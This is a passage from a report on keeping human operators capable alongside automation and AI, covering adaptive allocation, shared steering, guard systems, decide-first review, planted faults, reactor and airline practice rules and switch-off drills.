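In *adaptive allocation*, a task passes back and forth between the person and the machine. A pilot might steer and manage fuel for half an hour while software watches the engines, then watch the engines too for ten minutes, then hand that task back to the software. The switch can follow a timetable, or a computer can trigger it when the pilot's performance or workload crosses a set level. During their turns, pilots have to look at the engine readings, which should make them more likely to notice a fault that the software later misses.

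*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested whether a short period of manual work improves monitoring afterwards. It used the same kind of three-job flight simulation that had produced the standard evidence for complacency. Over three 30-minute sessions, software monitored the engines, and participants had to catch the malfunctions it occasionally missed. Halfway through, one group took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes. In a second group, only people who had been catching too few malfunctions took over, and in the control groups nobody did. All the groups caught few malfunctions in the first 40 minutes. After the manual period, the first two groups caught significantly more, although the software was monitoring the engines again.

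*The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993), a US Navy report on the same research, gives figures for an experiment of this design with 18 non-pilots. Before the manual spell, they caught about 35 per cent of the malfunctions that the software missed. Afterwards, the adaptive groups caught about 62 per cent and the control group about 30 per cent. In an earlier experiment, people who monitored the engines entirely by hand had caught about 75 per cent, so ten minutes of manual work recovered about two-thirds of the loss. Experienced pilots did better overall but showed the same pattern. The gain faded over the next 40 minutes, but in a further experiment, a second manual spell half an hour after the first kept detection up.

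The reason the manual spell helped is less clear. It may have restored the habit of looking at the gauges. But participants also met several malfunctions during those ten minutes, which would have reminded them that malfunctions happen, and people who expect more signals report more of them. In a plant where faults are years apart, ten minutes at the gauges would usually turn up none, so the benefit could be smaller. Participants also only had to report malfunctions, not diagnose them or bring an aircraft back under control.

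Later researchers mostly studied whether adaptive allocation keeps workload reasonable while everything is working. *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, found only one study that directly tested its effect on handling failures, the 1996 experiment. Some of the workload results are encouraging. In one experiment the review describes, a computer helped people with a tracking task when their brain activity indicated a high workload. They tracked better and found the work easier than a comparison group who received the same help at times unrelated to their own workload. Several other studies compared adaptive automation only with no automation, so any benefit may have come from the help itself rather than its timing.

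Each turn also requires a handover, which can disrupt the work. Morrison's report includes an experiment in which a tracking task switched to automation for two minutes at a time, between 3 and 10 times in each 20-minute session. In the preliminary results, performance was worse in sessions with more switches, but switching appeared to do less harm when participants chose the moment themselves. Another experiment in the report used ten-minute turns and found no drop in performance when people returned to manual work. O'Hara and Higgins describe a study of people playing Tetris in which switches in both directions disrupted play. In a simulated robot-vehicle task, switching did most harm when people were already busy. One proposed remedy is a short delay before each switch, so that a brief spike in workload doesn't trigger one.

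Letting people choose when to switch has drawbacks too. In one experiment that O'Hara and Higgins review, it improved their performance but also added to their workload. In a study in Morrison's report, tired participants used the available automation less, even as their performance got worse.

A rule based on workload may also make a later takeover harder. It gives the task to the machine when the person is busiest, so the person practises it mainly in quiet periods. If the automation then fails during a busy period, the person has to resume a task that the machine took over a few minutes earlier because the person had too much to do. A timetable avoids this problem, and in the 1996 experiment it worked about as well as a rule based on each person's performance.

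### Sharing the same control

Shared control avoids these handovers because the person and the machine act on the same control all the time. In a car with *haptic* (touch-based) shared control, a motor turns the steering wheel towards the path the software has planned. The driver holds the wheel and feels each push, going along with it around a bend and resisting if the car heads the wrong way. If the software makes a mistake, the first sign is a push in the wrong direction, and the driver's hands are already on the wheel. Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control*, argue that this approach fits the common advice that people should interact continuously with automation and keep final authority over it.

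*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared this arrangement with *traded control*, in which either the person or the machine steers. In a driving simulator, 24 people overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road at a fixed 50 km/h. Each made eight drives with automated steering, four in each mode. In the traded mode, the software gave up the steering when the driver pushed the wheel hard enough, and began to take it back about a second after the driver stopped pushing. Once per drive, the software steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to prevent a collision.

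| Measure | Difference with shared rather than traded control, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Reaction time | 1.33 shorter |
| Shortest time to collision | 0.35 longer |
| Greatest force on the wheel | 0.57 lower |
| Smoothness of the car's path | No clear difference |
| Opposing force between driver and software | No clear difference |

The difference in reaction times probably overstates the advantage of shared control. George and colleagues counted a reaction in the shared mode when the driver's force opposed the software's, but in the traded mode they counted it when authority switched between the two. A driver who holds the wheel firmly will oppose a sudden push before noticing anything wrong. Time to collision doesn't have this weakness, and shared control's advantage on that measure is much smaller. The drivers also came from one university community, knew that the software might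 fail, and met a failure in every drive. George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary evidence for their method of evaluation, not as general findings about shared control.

Shared control keeps the driver steering, but the driver gets used to the guidance and at first applies too little force when it stops. Suppose the motor supplies 60 per cent of the force needed to hold the car in a bend and the driver supplies the other 40. If the motor cuts out, the driver's usual effort is less than half of what the bend requires, and the car runs wide until the driver pushes harder.

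O'Hara and Higgins cite a 2015 experiment by Petermeijer and colleagues that found such after-effects. Continuous guidance harmed later lane keeping more than guidance that left drivers to steer on their own some of the time. An aid that pushes only when the car strays too far from its path therefore leaves the driver with more of the skill and effort needed to steer without it, but gives less help during ordinary driving.

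A continuous push can also be annoying or confusing. Drivers in the study by George and colleagues complained when the wheel resisted them or the software seemed to be working toward a different goal. They liked gentle guidance that matched what they already wanted to do, but such guidance adds little when the driver is wrong. Specialists still disagree about which arrangement is better. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) presents arguments that its three authors developed over ten years of classroom debates with one another.

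### The person acts and the machine guards

If the machine acts only when the car is in danger, the driver does all the ordinary driving and the machine is the backup. With automatic emergency braking, for example, the driver steers, accelerates and brakes as usual while sensors measure the distance to whatever is ahead. If a collision is close and the driver has not braked hard enough, the car brakes.

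This reverses the usual arrangement, in which a person watches a machine for rare mistakes. The sensors monitor continuously, while the driver pays attention to traffic because driving requires it, and practises steering and braking on every trip. Sellen and Horvitz (2023), in *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, recall that when autopilots were new, some specialists asked whether computers should monitor the pilots instead. Their everyday example is the spelling checker, which marks possible errors in what a person writes.

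Keeping the driver at work also means that a silent failure doesn't require a takeover. If an automatic emergency brake stops working, the driver may never find out, but is still driving and has lost only the protection against a mistake. When an automated car stops steering, nobody is steering until the driver notices.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, found that on public roads, cars with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking ran into the back of other vehicles about half as often as cars without them. That comparison is with unaided drivers, so it can't show whether a driver with these systems is safer than a highly automated car.

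In a simulator experiment described by O'Hara and Higgins, Itoh and Inagaki tested how forcefully an automated guard should act. When a driver began an unsafe lane change, the car sounded an alert, stiffened the steering wheel, or overrode the driver and steered to a safe position. Overriding worked best, and the two milder responses did about as well as each other. Drivers found all three acceptable but rated overriding lowest.

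*Flight-envelope protection* applies the same principle to aircraft. On an Airbus in normal operation, a pilot can pull the stick all the way back and the flight-control computers still keep the wing below the angle at which it stalls. After US Airways flight 1549 lost thrust, the captain started the auxiliary power unit early, and the NTSB credited this with keeping the stall protection available during the landing on the Hudson. The Air France 447 crew lost this protection when the airspeed readings became unreliable and the computers switched it off. A guard that relies on the same sensors as the autopilot can fail just when the autopilot hands over control.

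Toyota's research institute has proposed extending this approach to driving as a whole, in a concept called Guardian. The driver stays in control throughout, but if the software predicts a crash, it corrects the car's path and speed by blending its commands with the driver's. Toyota compares this to the flight controls of a fighter aircraft, which turn the pilot's stick movements into manoeuvres the aircraft can safely make. Guardian is more demanding than emergency braking because the software must judge many possible manoeuvres instead of deciding only whether to brake.

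A guard can also intervene when nothing is wrong. A car that brakes hard for a shadow may cause a collision. MCAS, the software on the 737 MAX, shows how dangerous an automatic correction can be if it is strong, relies on one sensor and is difficult to stop, although MCAS was not a full envelope-protection system. The pilots had to notice that the automation was wrong and take control away from it, which a guard is meant to make unnecessary.

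An automated system with a fallback operator can be safer than a person working with an automated guard. Suppose an automated car fails once in 10,000 hours and 40 per cent of takeovers go wrong, which gives 4 crashes per 100,000 hours. If a person driving by hand makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours, a guard that catches 90 per cent of those errors still leaves 10 crashes per 100,000 hours. It would have to catch 96 per cent to match the automated car. If drivers take less care because they trust the guard, there will be more crashes.

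The arrangement also needs a driver in every vehicle, so it saves no labour and can't replace the remote adviser who covers 43 robotaxis. It works only where engineers can specify what counts as danger. A computer can calculate when a wing is about to stall, but it can't apply a similar limit to a doctor's diagnosis without first making its own.

### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

When the machine has its own answer, designers can hide it until the person has decided. A radiologist, for example, would read the scan and record a finding before seeing the AI's. If the two disagree, the radiologist looks again and makes a final decision. An office worker could review a contract or an insurance claim the same way. Working through the whole case every time should preserve the person's ability to do it when the AI is unavailable.

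The order also affects whether people catch the AI's mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence of *anchoring*, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. The inexperienced readers of breast X-rays who did so badly when the AI was wrong show how strongly a wrong suggestion can influence people. Mitchell and colleagues recommend adding friction to AI agents at chosen points, because people find it hard to switch from quick, habitual judgement to careful analysis partway through a task.

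In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several ways of adding friction to an AI system that gave advice about food, such as making people decide before they saw its suggestion. As a group, these methods reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than simply explaining the advice did. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company that chooses its design by user satisfaction may reject the most effective ones.

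Deciding first can also make people reject good advice. In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked veterinary radiologists to interpret X-rays with AI help. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

If the AI is usually right, wrongly overruling it can cancel the benefit of having doctors decide before they see its answer. Suppose an AI is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, and doctors who see its answer first accept 20 of those errors. If deciding first halves that number, it prevents 10 errors. But if it also leads doctors to overrule the AI in 1 per cent of the 950 cases where it is right, it adds 9.5 errors. At 2 per cent it adds 19, and patients would be better off if the doctors had seen the AI's answer first.

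In a 2025 trial comparing the two orders, Selin Everett and colleagues had 70 clinicians work through written diagnostic cases. Some saw the AI's opinion first and others gave their own first, after which the AI summarized where the two agreed and differed.

| Who made the diagnosis | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Clinicians who decided first | 82% |
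| Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first | 85% |
| AI alone | 90% |

Both groups with AI did better than the clinicians without it, but the difference between deciding first and seeing the AI's answer first was not statistically significant. The trial therefore gives no evidence that deciding first improves diagnosis while the AI is working. It did not test whether months of deciding first would leave clinicians more capable without the AI, and that possible benefit is the main reason for a fallback operator to work this way. The summary may have narrowed the difference between the two AI groups by drawing the AI-first group's attention to disagreements they might otherwise have missed.

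The person's own analysis also takes time. In another 2025 trial, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave doctors access to GPT-4 while they made decisions about patient care. These doctors scored 6.5 percentage points higher than a group without it, but spent about two minutes longer on each case. They did not have to decide before consulting GPT-4, so the trial measured how much time combining a doctor's reasoning with an AI's can add, not how much time deciding first adds. At 60 cases a day, two extra minutes per case would add two hours.

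A clinic could reduce this extra time by asking for an independent decision in only some cases. If it picked one case in five at random, the doctor who reads 60 cases a day would spend 24 extra minutes a day instead of 120. The clinic would also get a regular record of how well its doctors did on real patients before seeing the AI's answer, without switching the AI off. However, doctors who know that the AI's answer is coming may put less effort into their own. At worst, they will enter any plausible finding to make the AI's answer appear.

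### Work that makes no difference

Entering a finding only to unlock the next screen is busywork. Designers often ask for this kind of activity because it is easy to check. A car can detect hands on the wheel, and a control-room supervisor can count the entries in a log. But Bainbridge noted that log entries do not show that a person is following the task, and the Volvo experiments found the same for hands on the wheel. Gan and Gan similarly write that requiring people to click does not establish that they are learning anything.

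In real engagement, unlike busywork, the person's choice affects what happens next. A driver who steers badly sees the car drift, and a radiologist who misses a tumour finds out when the AI marks it. Someone who copies a pressure reading into a log gets no feedback from the plant, because the plant would behave the same way if the entry were wrong.

Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, created an extreme case of busywork in the laboratory. Participants used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving bar. Without their knowledge, a computer corrected anywhere from none to all of their error. With full correction, the joystick had no effect, but participants had to keep moving it because the cursor vanished if they stopped for more than a second.

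When the computer corrected a moderate amount of their error, people felt more in control than when they did everything themselves, apparently because the cursor went where they wanted. The feeling began to decline only when the computer corrected more than 90 per cent of the error. When it corrected all the error, people felt less in control than they did without help, although they thought their performance was excellent. Ueda and colleagues plot an example in which the participant's joystick movements no longer followed the target at all.

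Ueda and colleagues suggest that a small contribution may be enough to maintain an operator's sense of control. That is a reason not to treat this feeling as evidence that a fallback operator can take over, because someone who supplies a tenth of the steering may feel fully in charge and still be unable to supply the rest. In the motorcycle experiment by George and colleagues, slower reactions even coincided with a stronger feeling of having enough control. Neither result shows how people would perform after the automation had stopped for good. A designer can learn that only by switching the automation off and measuring what people do.

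### When engagement is worth its cost

Even real engagement can do more harm than good, because people make mistakes in ordinary work that the machine would not have made. A simple test compares that harm with the harm that better takeovers prevent. Let f be the number of failures per hour that need a takeover. Let p₀ be the share of takeovers that end in harm when people only monitor, p₁ the share when they are engaged, and r the extra harm per hour that their engagement causes in normal operation. If all the harms are equally serious, engagement pays when

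r < f × (p₀ − p₁)

Suppose the automation fails once in 10,000 hours, and keeping the operator engaged cuts the share of failed takeovers from 40 to 10 per cent. Engagement then prevents 0.0001 × 0.3 harms per hour, or 3 per 100,000 hours. If it adds more harm than that during normal operation, people would be safer with a bored operator as the backup.

As failures become rarer, the limit shrinks in proportion. The last column of the table shows how much of the work people could do by hand before reaching the limit, if the machine causes 1 harm per 100,000 hours of normal operation and a person causes 11. Manual work then adds 10 harms per 100,000 hours.

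| One failure in | Extra routine harm allowed per 100,000 hours | Largest share of work by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 30 | All of it |
| 10,000 hours | 3 | 30% |
| 100,000 hours | 0.3 | 3% |
| 10 million hours | 0.003 | 0.03% |

With one failure in 10 million hours, the operator could work by hand for about 36 minutes in a 2,000-hour working year. The table also assumes that this little manual work produces the full improvement in takeovers, which becomes harder to believe further down the table.

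As failures become rarer, the engagement formula of Singh and colleagues requires more engagement, while the break-even test allows less. A company whose system is very reliable and outperforms its staff therefore can't expect to preserve their skill through ordinary work without causing more harm than it prevents. Practice away from the live system avoids that routine harm.

The results on taking turns offer a rough example. Ten minutes of manual work in every 90 is 11 per cent of the time, which would add about 1.1 harms per 100,000 hours at the rates in the table. In Morrison's figures, the share of malfunctions that people missed fell from about 65 to 38 per cent, a drop of 27 percentage points. Suppose every missed malfunction led to harm and every detected one ended safely. With one failure in 10,000 hours, the manual spells would then prevent about 2.7 harms per 100,000 hours, more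 than they added. With one failure in 100,000 hours, they would prevent about 0.27, fewer than they added. This calculation overstates the benefit of taking turns, because the benefit faded between spells and a person who notices a malfunction must still take over safely.

Handovers count towards routine harm too. If one handover in 100,000 causes an accident and the system makes two an hour, they add 2 harms per 100,000 hours. That is two-thirds of the allowance in the original example, not counting harm from mistakes in the manual work itself.

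If engagement improves routine results, r is negative and the arrangement passes the test at any failure rate. Suppose a person and a machine working together cause 1 fewer harm per 100,000 hours than the machine alone. If the machine fails once every 10,000 hours, better takeovers prevent another 3 harms, for a total of 4. If it fails once every 10 million hours, the total is 1.003, almost all of it from ordinary operation. For very reliable systems, the safety case for keeping people engaged is therefore strong only if they improve routine results.

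To show that the person adds something, a study has to compare the person and machine together with the machine alone. Drivers with emergency braking do better than drivers without it, and clinicians in the diagnosis trial did better with AI than their colleagues did without it, but neither result shows that the person improves on the machine. The clinicians using AI scored no better than the AI alone, though the trial's written cases leave out much of what a doctor can add by examining and questioning a patient.

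The test needs adjusting when some harms are worse than others. If one failed takeover does as much damage as 50 routine mistakes, the limit in the original example rises from 3 to 150 per 100,000 hours. An airline might accept many small deviations in hand-flown approaches to prevent one crash, as long as the hand flying does not itself cause crashes.

The failure rate is often the hardest number to establish. If a system has run for 100,000 hours without a failure, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 per 100,000 hours, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. With the same improvement in takeovers, the allowance for routine harm could be anything from almost nothing to 0.9 per 100,000 hours. A designer who assumes the failure rate is zero will conclude that any engagement that does some harm in normal operation is not worthwhile.

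## Practice, drills and planted faults

Employers who automate routine work can still keep their staff capable through practice. Practice requires paid hours and equipment, but a pilot can stall a simulator without hurting anyone. Choosing the right kind of practice is difficult because keeping one ability fresh may let another fade.

### What each kind of practice preserves

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. If managers found that idea laughable, she wrote, they had to provide simulator practice. Live control is the only way to practice on the real equipment in its current condition, which may include a faulty pump. But operators seldom face a failure during this practice, and their mistakes have real consequences.

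Even a very primitive simulator can teach how a process behaves. Bainbridge cited research in which simple pictures of a control panel were enough to train people to detect some faults. This works if the fault produces a recognisable steady pattern of readings and the operator has time to wait for it. If the operator has to notice how readings change over time, the simulator must show those changes. Neither kind of simulator teaches people to choose a remedy or deal with an unknown fault.

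Training operators to react quickly and accurately requires a simulator that closely matches the real controls. Bainbridge thought operators could use heavily practised responses to "buy time", steadying the process by habit before working out what was wrong. They would need frequent practice, and engineers would need to be sure the drills covered every category of failure. If an emergency required more actions than a person could take in time, the machine would have to do some of them.

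Airlines have good reason to practise dangerous failures on the ground. In March 1967 a Delta Air Lines DC-8 crashed near New Orleans while its crew rehearsed a landing with two of its four engines out. The crash killed all 6 people on board and 13 on the ground.

| Form of practice | What it preserves best | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Manual spells in live operation | Routine control and knowledge of the current state | Rare failures |
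| Simple simulator | Understanding of the process and recognition of known faults | Exact timing and feel |
| High-fidelity simulator | Fast responses to known emergencies | Behaviour that engineers cannot model |
| Unannounced exercise | Recognising a problem and choosing a response when surprised | Faults that the planners did not imagine |

Training needs to include surprises because Casner, Geven and Williams found that pilots who handle an expected emergency well may handle the same one badly when it comes without warning. In 2018 Annemarie Landman and colleagues tested such training with 20 airline pilots, who practised controlling a faulty aircraft in a simulator. Half had predictable training, and half met varied problems without knowing what was coming. The second group did better when both groups later faced an unexpected problem. The experiment supports unpredictable training,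 but with ten pilots in each group it can't give a reliable estimate of the benefit or show how long it lasts.

### Practice rules for reactor operators

US federal regulations set minimum practice for nuclear reactor operators (eCFR, *Subpart F—Licenses*). To keep an active licence at a power reactor, an operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours on shift under supervision before returning to duty, including a full tour of the plant and every required shift handover. These requirements address knowledge of the plant's current condition as well as skill.

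The minimum of seven 8-hour shifts a quarter comes to 56 hours, roughly a tenth of a full-time job. If the shifts are quiet, the operator may spend nearly all of that time watching, so the minimum cannot preserve emergency skills by itself. Operators must also pass an operating test every year and complete a retraining programme that lasts no more than two years and includes a written examination.

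The regulation lists 27 manoeuvres and abnormal events for operators to practise where they apply to the plant's design. Operators practise 12 of them every year, including start-up, shutdown, loss of coolant and loss of electrical power. They practise the other 15 every two years, including stuck control rods and a fault in an automatic system that affects the nuclear reaction. That makes 39 rehearsals in two years, or one every 19 days on average. An operator may never see most of these events outside a simulator.

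Plants have some leeway in meeting the requirement. Senior operators get credit for directing an exercise while somebody else works the controls. When a plant rehearses an emergency at its real control panel, operators are allowed to talk through their actions without touching anything. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may also approve replacing the list with a programme based on a "systems approach to training", in which the plant derives its training from an analysis of the job.

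Some of these rules may soon change, because in September 2026 the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of its reactor regulations. The changes would include more flexibility in licensing control-room staff, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026). The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* lists the operator-licensing rules among those affected, but neither source mentions a change to the practice minimums.

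Gan and Gan point out that such rules count practice and require tests at fixed intervals, whereas a safety case depends on how well people would perform without help and how long that ability would last. Suppose, for illustration, that a skill fades by 5 per cent a month and each refresher fully restores it. Just before the next refresher, people would retain 86 per cent of it on a three-month schedule, 54 per cent on a yearly one and 29 per cent on a two-year one. A test straight after a refresher is therefore misleading, because it measures people at their best and an emergency could come at any point in the cycle.

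### Advice to fly by hand

The equivalent rule for US airline pilots is much less demanding. eCFR's *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification* requires three takeoffs and landings in the type of aircraft within the previous 90 days, and an airline may have its pilots do them in an approved simulator. Pilots who miss the minimum must make three takeoffs and landings under a check pilot's supervision. One takeoff must include a simulated failure of the most critical engine, and one landing must follow an instrument approach in the worst visibility the airline's authorisation allows.

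The rule does not mention flying without the autopilot, but it ensures a little manual practice because pilots normally fly takeoffs and most landings by hand. If each takeoff and landing together involve five minutes of hand flying, the minimum is 15 minutes in 90 days. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that the 747 pilots in the study by Casner and colleagues had flown an average of 623 hours in the past year. At that rate, 15 minutes is less than 0.2 per cent of their flying time over 90 days.

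US rules for private flying partly reflect how different skills fade. Werfelman reports that regulators drew on the 1971 experiment in which pilots forgot procedures sooner than they lost control skills. The rules let a pilot fly alone by sight after almost two years without flying, but bar instrument flying, which demands more thought, after six months.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has mostly relied on advice to airlines. Gan and Gan recount that in 2013 it cited an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to include hand flying in training and ordinary flights. A joint government and industry working group made a similar recommendation later that year. In November 2013 the FAA also issued a binding rule that gave airlines until March 2019 to add certain simulator exercises, including full stalls, unreliable airspeed and recovery from unusual attitudes. The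 Air France and China Airlines crews had lacked some of that training.

In 2016, three years after the FAA told airlines to encourage hand flying, the Department of Transportation's Inspector General reviewed the results. The audit found that the FAA had no process for ensuring that pilots trained to use and monitor automation also stayed proficient at flying by hand. The agency was also not in a good position to determine how often pilots flew by hand, so it could not tell whether they were doing it more.

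The FAA repeated its advice in 2017. In 2022 it published fuller guidance recommending that airlines give pilots regular opportunities to fly manually, but this too is advisory. As of July 2026, the rule on recent experience still set no minimum for hand flying. Measuring hand flying should not be difficult, because flight recorders on modern airliners log when the autopilot is engaged. An airline could count each pilot's minutes of hand flying and compare them with simulator scores. The comparison seems worthwhile because the two studies linked recent practice to manual skill.

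### False threats in the X-ray machine

Simulator sessions happen away from the job, so they do little to keep a person attentive during an ordinary shift. Planted faults make the rare event occur during normal work.

Airport security has the best-known example. Screeners almost never see a real bomb, which makes them prone to the low-prevalence effect: people miss a target more often when it is rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching cluttered images for a tool missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one and 30 per cent when only 1 image in 100 did.

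*Threat image projection* makes screeners see threats more often. Software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the software shows that the item was fictitious, and the bag goes on its way. If the screener misses it, the software shows that they did. Supervisors get a record of detections and misses.

The inspector example shows why planting faults could work. Suppose planted cases raise the share of faulty cases from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the criterion c falls from 2.3 to 1.1. The inspector then detects 46 per cent of faults, including real ones, instead of 10 per cent, but false alarms rise from about 5 to about 180 per 10,000 sound cases. Detection improves entirely because the inspector accepts weaker evidence of a fault, and the improvement requires planted faults that look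 like real ones.

Planted images also give screeners feedback within seconds when they miss a knife, whereas they will probably never hear about a real one they overlooked. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of searching with frequent targets and immediate feedback reduced the number of rare targets people missed afterwards.

Researchers can't easily measure whether planted images help screeners find real bombs, because screeners meet so few. Screeners may also get better at spotting planted images by learning what is in the picture library, so airports have to keep adding new ones. The images also don't test whether screeners search a bag properly or find something hidden under a passenger's clothes. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover government testers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through US checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, although US airports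 had used planted images for years.

### Seeded errors in checking work

Managers can also plant errors to test other kinds of checking, such as code review or the review of AI-written reports. Gan and Gan recommend this when natural errors are too rare to measure how well people detect them. Someone inserts known errors into some verified cases, and reviewers check a mix of seeded and clean cases. The clean cases are needed because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every seeded error.

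The results can also give an estimate of the errors that remain. Harlan Mills proposed this for software in the early 1970s. If reviewers find s of the S seeded errors and also find n genuine ones, and both kinds are equally easy to find, the estimated number of genuine errors is

n × S/s

Reviewers who find 15 of 20 seeded errors have found three-quarters of them. If they also find 30 genuine errors, those are probably about three-quarters of the total, which would be 40, so they have missed about 10. This estimate is too low if the seeded errors were easier to spot than the genuine ones. That is a serious weakness, because people who invent errors tend to invent the kinds they already know about. Gan and Gan accept a version of it, noting that seeded cases measure detection only of the kinds of error that were seeded.

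The same cases can test both the automated checker and how people use it. Suppose staff have a d′² of 2.7 without the checker, and the checker alone has 6.3. If their evidence is independent, together they should reach about 9. If they reach only 7, either their evidence overlaps or people aren't making full use of the checker, perhaps because they defer to its verdict and neglect their own evidence. A fall in the checker's own score on new cases would reveal a failure even if it appeared to be running normally.

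### Would planted faults destroy trust?

Bainbridge rejected a similar remedy. People often suggested making signals more frequent, since vigilance suffers when they are rare. She replied that artificially raising the rate of computer failure would be a mistake, because operators would stop trusting the system. She cited an experiment in which operators performed worse with a computer's help, because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

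Her objection applies to making the automation fail. Threat image projection leaves the X-ray machine working normally and adds a fictitious threat to the image of the bag, so a screener who finds ten fictitious guns in a week has no reason to think the machine is unreliable. The software also identifies each planted image straight afterwards, so screeners know which threats were real. A manager can plant an error in a document for the same purpose without making the automated checker worse.

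Planted faults are harder to keep separate from real ones when people are supposed to be watching the automation itself. An autopilot deliberately made to drift off course would look unreliable, at least until somebody explained. Designers can instead put the false failure in a simulator, or show it on a training display while the real controller keeps running. They should also keep a separate record of genuine failures, so that operators can judge how reliable the system is.

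Planted faults may also make people slower to act on real ones, because an operator who has seen many tests may assume that the next alarm is another. Screeners have little reason to guess whether a signal is planted, because pressing the button does no harm and the software immediately shows them the answer. In a chemical plant, an operator who took a planted reading seriously might shut down a healthy process before anyone could intervene. Planted signals therefore suit work in which someone can stop the response before it does harm.

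### Breaking software on purpose

Some software companies deliberately make real equipment fail. Around 2010, Netflix engineers built Chaos Monkey, a program that switches off randomly chosen servers in the live service. The service has spare servers to take over the load, so if customers notice a problem, the engineers have found a weakness. The program runs during working hours, when staff are available to fix what it exposes.

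Google has run a large disaster exercise regularly since 2006, in which organisers cut off services or declare an office unreachable to see whether the remaining teams can cope. Chubby, a widely used internal system at Google, posed a different problem because it failed so rarely that other teams built software as if it never would. According to Google's 2016 book on site reliability engineering, if Chubby had not used up its permitted downtime in a quarter, its engineers deliberately took it down. Teams that had come to depend on it without a fallback then discovered the problem during a short, supervised outage.

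Losing trust is less of a problem here, because Google wanted the other teams to trust Chubby less. They were counting on it to be more reliable than its engineers had promised. Deliberate failures of this kind wouldn't help an operator who already trusts a machine about as much as its record deserves.

The published evidence consists mainly of companies' accounts of their own success. In September 2014, Amazon had to restart many of the machines that Netflix rented. Netflix reported that 218 of its more than 2,700 live database servers restarted and 22 did not come back, but that customers saw no interruption. Software replaced most of the failed servers automatically. This is evidence that the exercises had made the software robust, but not that the engineers had become better at repairs. If the software now handles those failures, the engineers get less practice with them.

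### Faults that nobody can rehearse

A simulator can reproduce only the failures that its builders know about. Bainbridge noted that they may not know how a plant would behave in a failure that they can predict but that has never happened. Boeing's 737 MAX tests left out the alerts that a bad sensor would cause, so practice in a simulator set up the same way would have prepared pilots for an easier emergency than the real one.

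She proposed teaching general strategies rather than specific responses. An instructor can choose a rare event that trainees do not expect and make them solve it from what they know about the plant. This cannot prepare them for truly unknown properties of the system, but it gives them practice in diagnosis, unlike a drill with a familiar answer. In the study of 747 pilots, Werfelman reports, 81 per cent said they had received considerable training in dealing with puzzling instrument readings, yet many failed to cross-check a faulty instrument against a good one.

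Practice also cannot provide situation awareness. A pilot who rehearsed unreliable airspeed that morning may still not know what the autopilot has been correcting for in the past ten minutes.

### Switching the AI off

An institution may have skilled staff and still be unable to run without its AI. Some people who work on AI safety therefore want hospitals, chemical plants and similar institutions to hold exercises showing that they can operate safely without it for 72 hours. Before the exercise, managers would decide which conditions require switching the AI off and who has the authority to do it. Observers would record how long staff took to reach stable manual operation, how many errors they made and how many of them had worked that way before. When the AI was switched back on, it would at first only advise, while people continued to do the work and compared their decisions with its suggestions.

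A drill in which staff work without the automation tests capacity as well as skill. Suppose a hospital's radiologists can read 1,000 scans a day with AI and 700 without it, and 900 arrive each day. After three days without AI, 600 scans are waiting, even if every reading was correct. When the AI returns, the department can clear only 100 of them a day, so it needs six more days to catch up. Testing only the accuracy of individual doctors would not reveal this backlog or the need for a plan to decide which scans can wait.

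Gan and Gan propose adapting the reactor rules for people who check AI work. Reviewers would do a minimum amount of unaided checking and take a periodic test without the tool. Anyone who fell below the minimum would return to reviewing under supervision. This minimum would depend on how many errors the organisation needs to catch, instead of being a fixed number of hours.

Testing people on real work without the AI can cause harm if the AI normally improves the results. A clinic that switches off a useful detection aid for three days may miss growths it would otherwise have found. It can avoid much of this harm by having doctors record their findings unaided, then running the AI on the same images before anyone acts on the findings. This measures the doctors' skill but not the clinic's ability to handle its caseload without the AI, which managers could study in a separate exercise with copies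 of old cases.

The length of the test should match the interruption the institution is preparing for. Three days may be enough for a failed software update. If replacing a lost supplier would take four months, managers also need to know whether skills would last until new training took effect, which is the problem Gan and Gan address in their calculation of reserves. The date matters too, because if staff know months ahead when the AI will be switched off, managers can put their most experienced people on duty that week, and the exercise will show little about who would be there on an ordinary night.

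## Designs that do not need a hurried takeover

A designer can have the machine handle an emergency instead of drilling people to do it. The machine stops the process or holds it steady, so that people can take over later without hurry. This is the main alternative to keeping people engaged in normal operation, and it suits some systems much better than others.

### Bainbridge's rule

Bainbridge based the choice on how quickly a failure does harm and how easily the process can stop.

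| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| Shutting down is simple and cheap | The machine shuts down by itself |
| The process can safely run on for several minutes | An operator works out what is happening and shuts it down |
| There is less time, but more than a few seconds | An operator steadies the process with a heavily practised response, and the machine performs any actions that would take the person too long |
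| Harm follows within a few seconds | The machine responds, however much it costs to make it reliable |
| Harm follows within seconds and no reliable automatic response exists | Nobody should build the process if the cost of failure is unacceptable |

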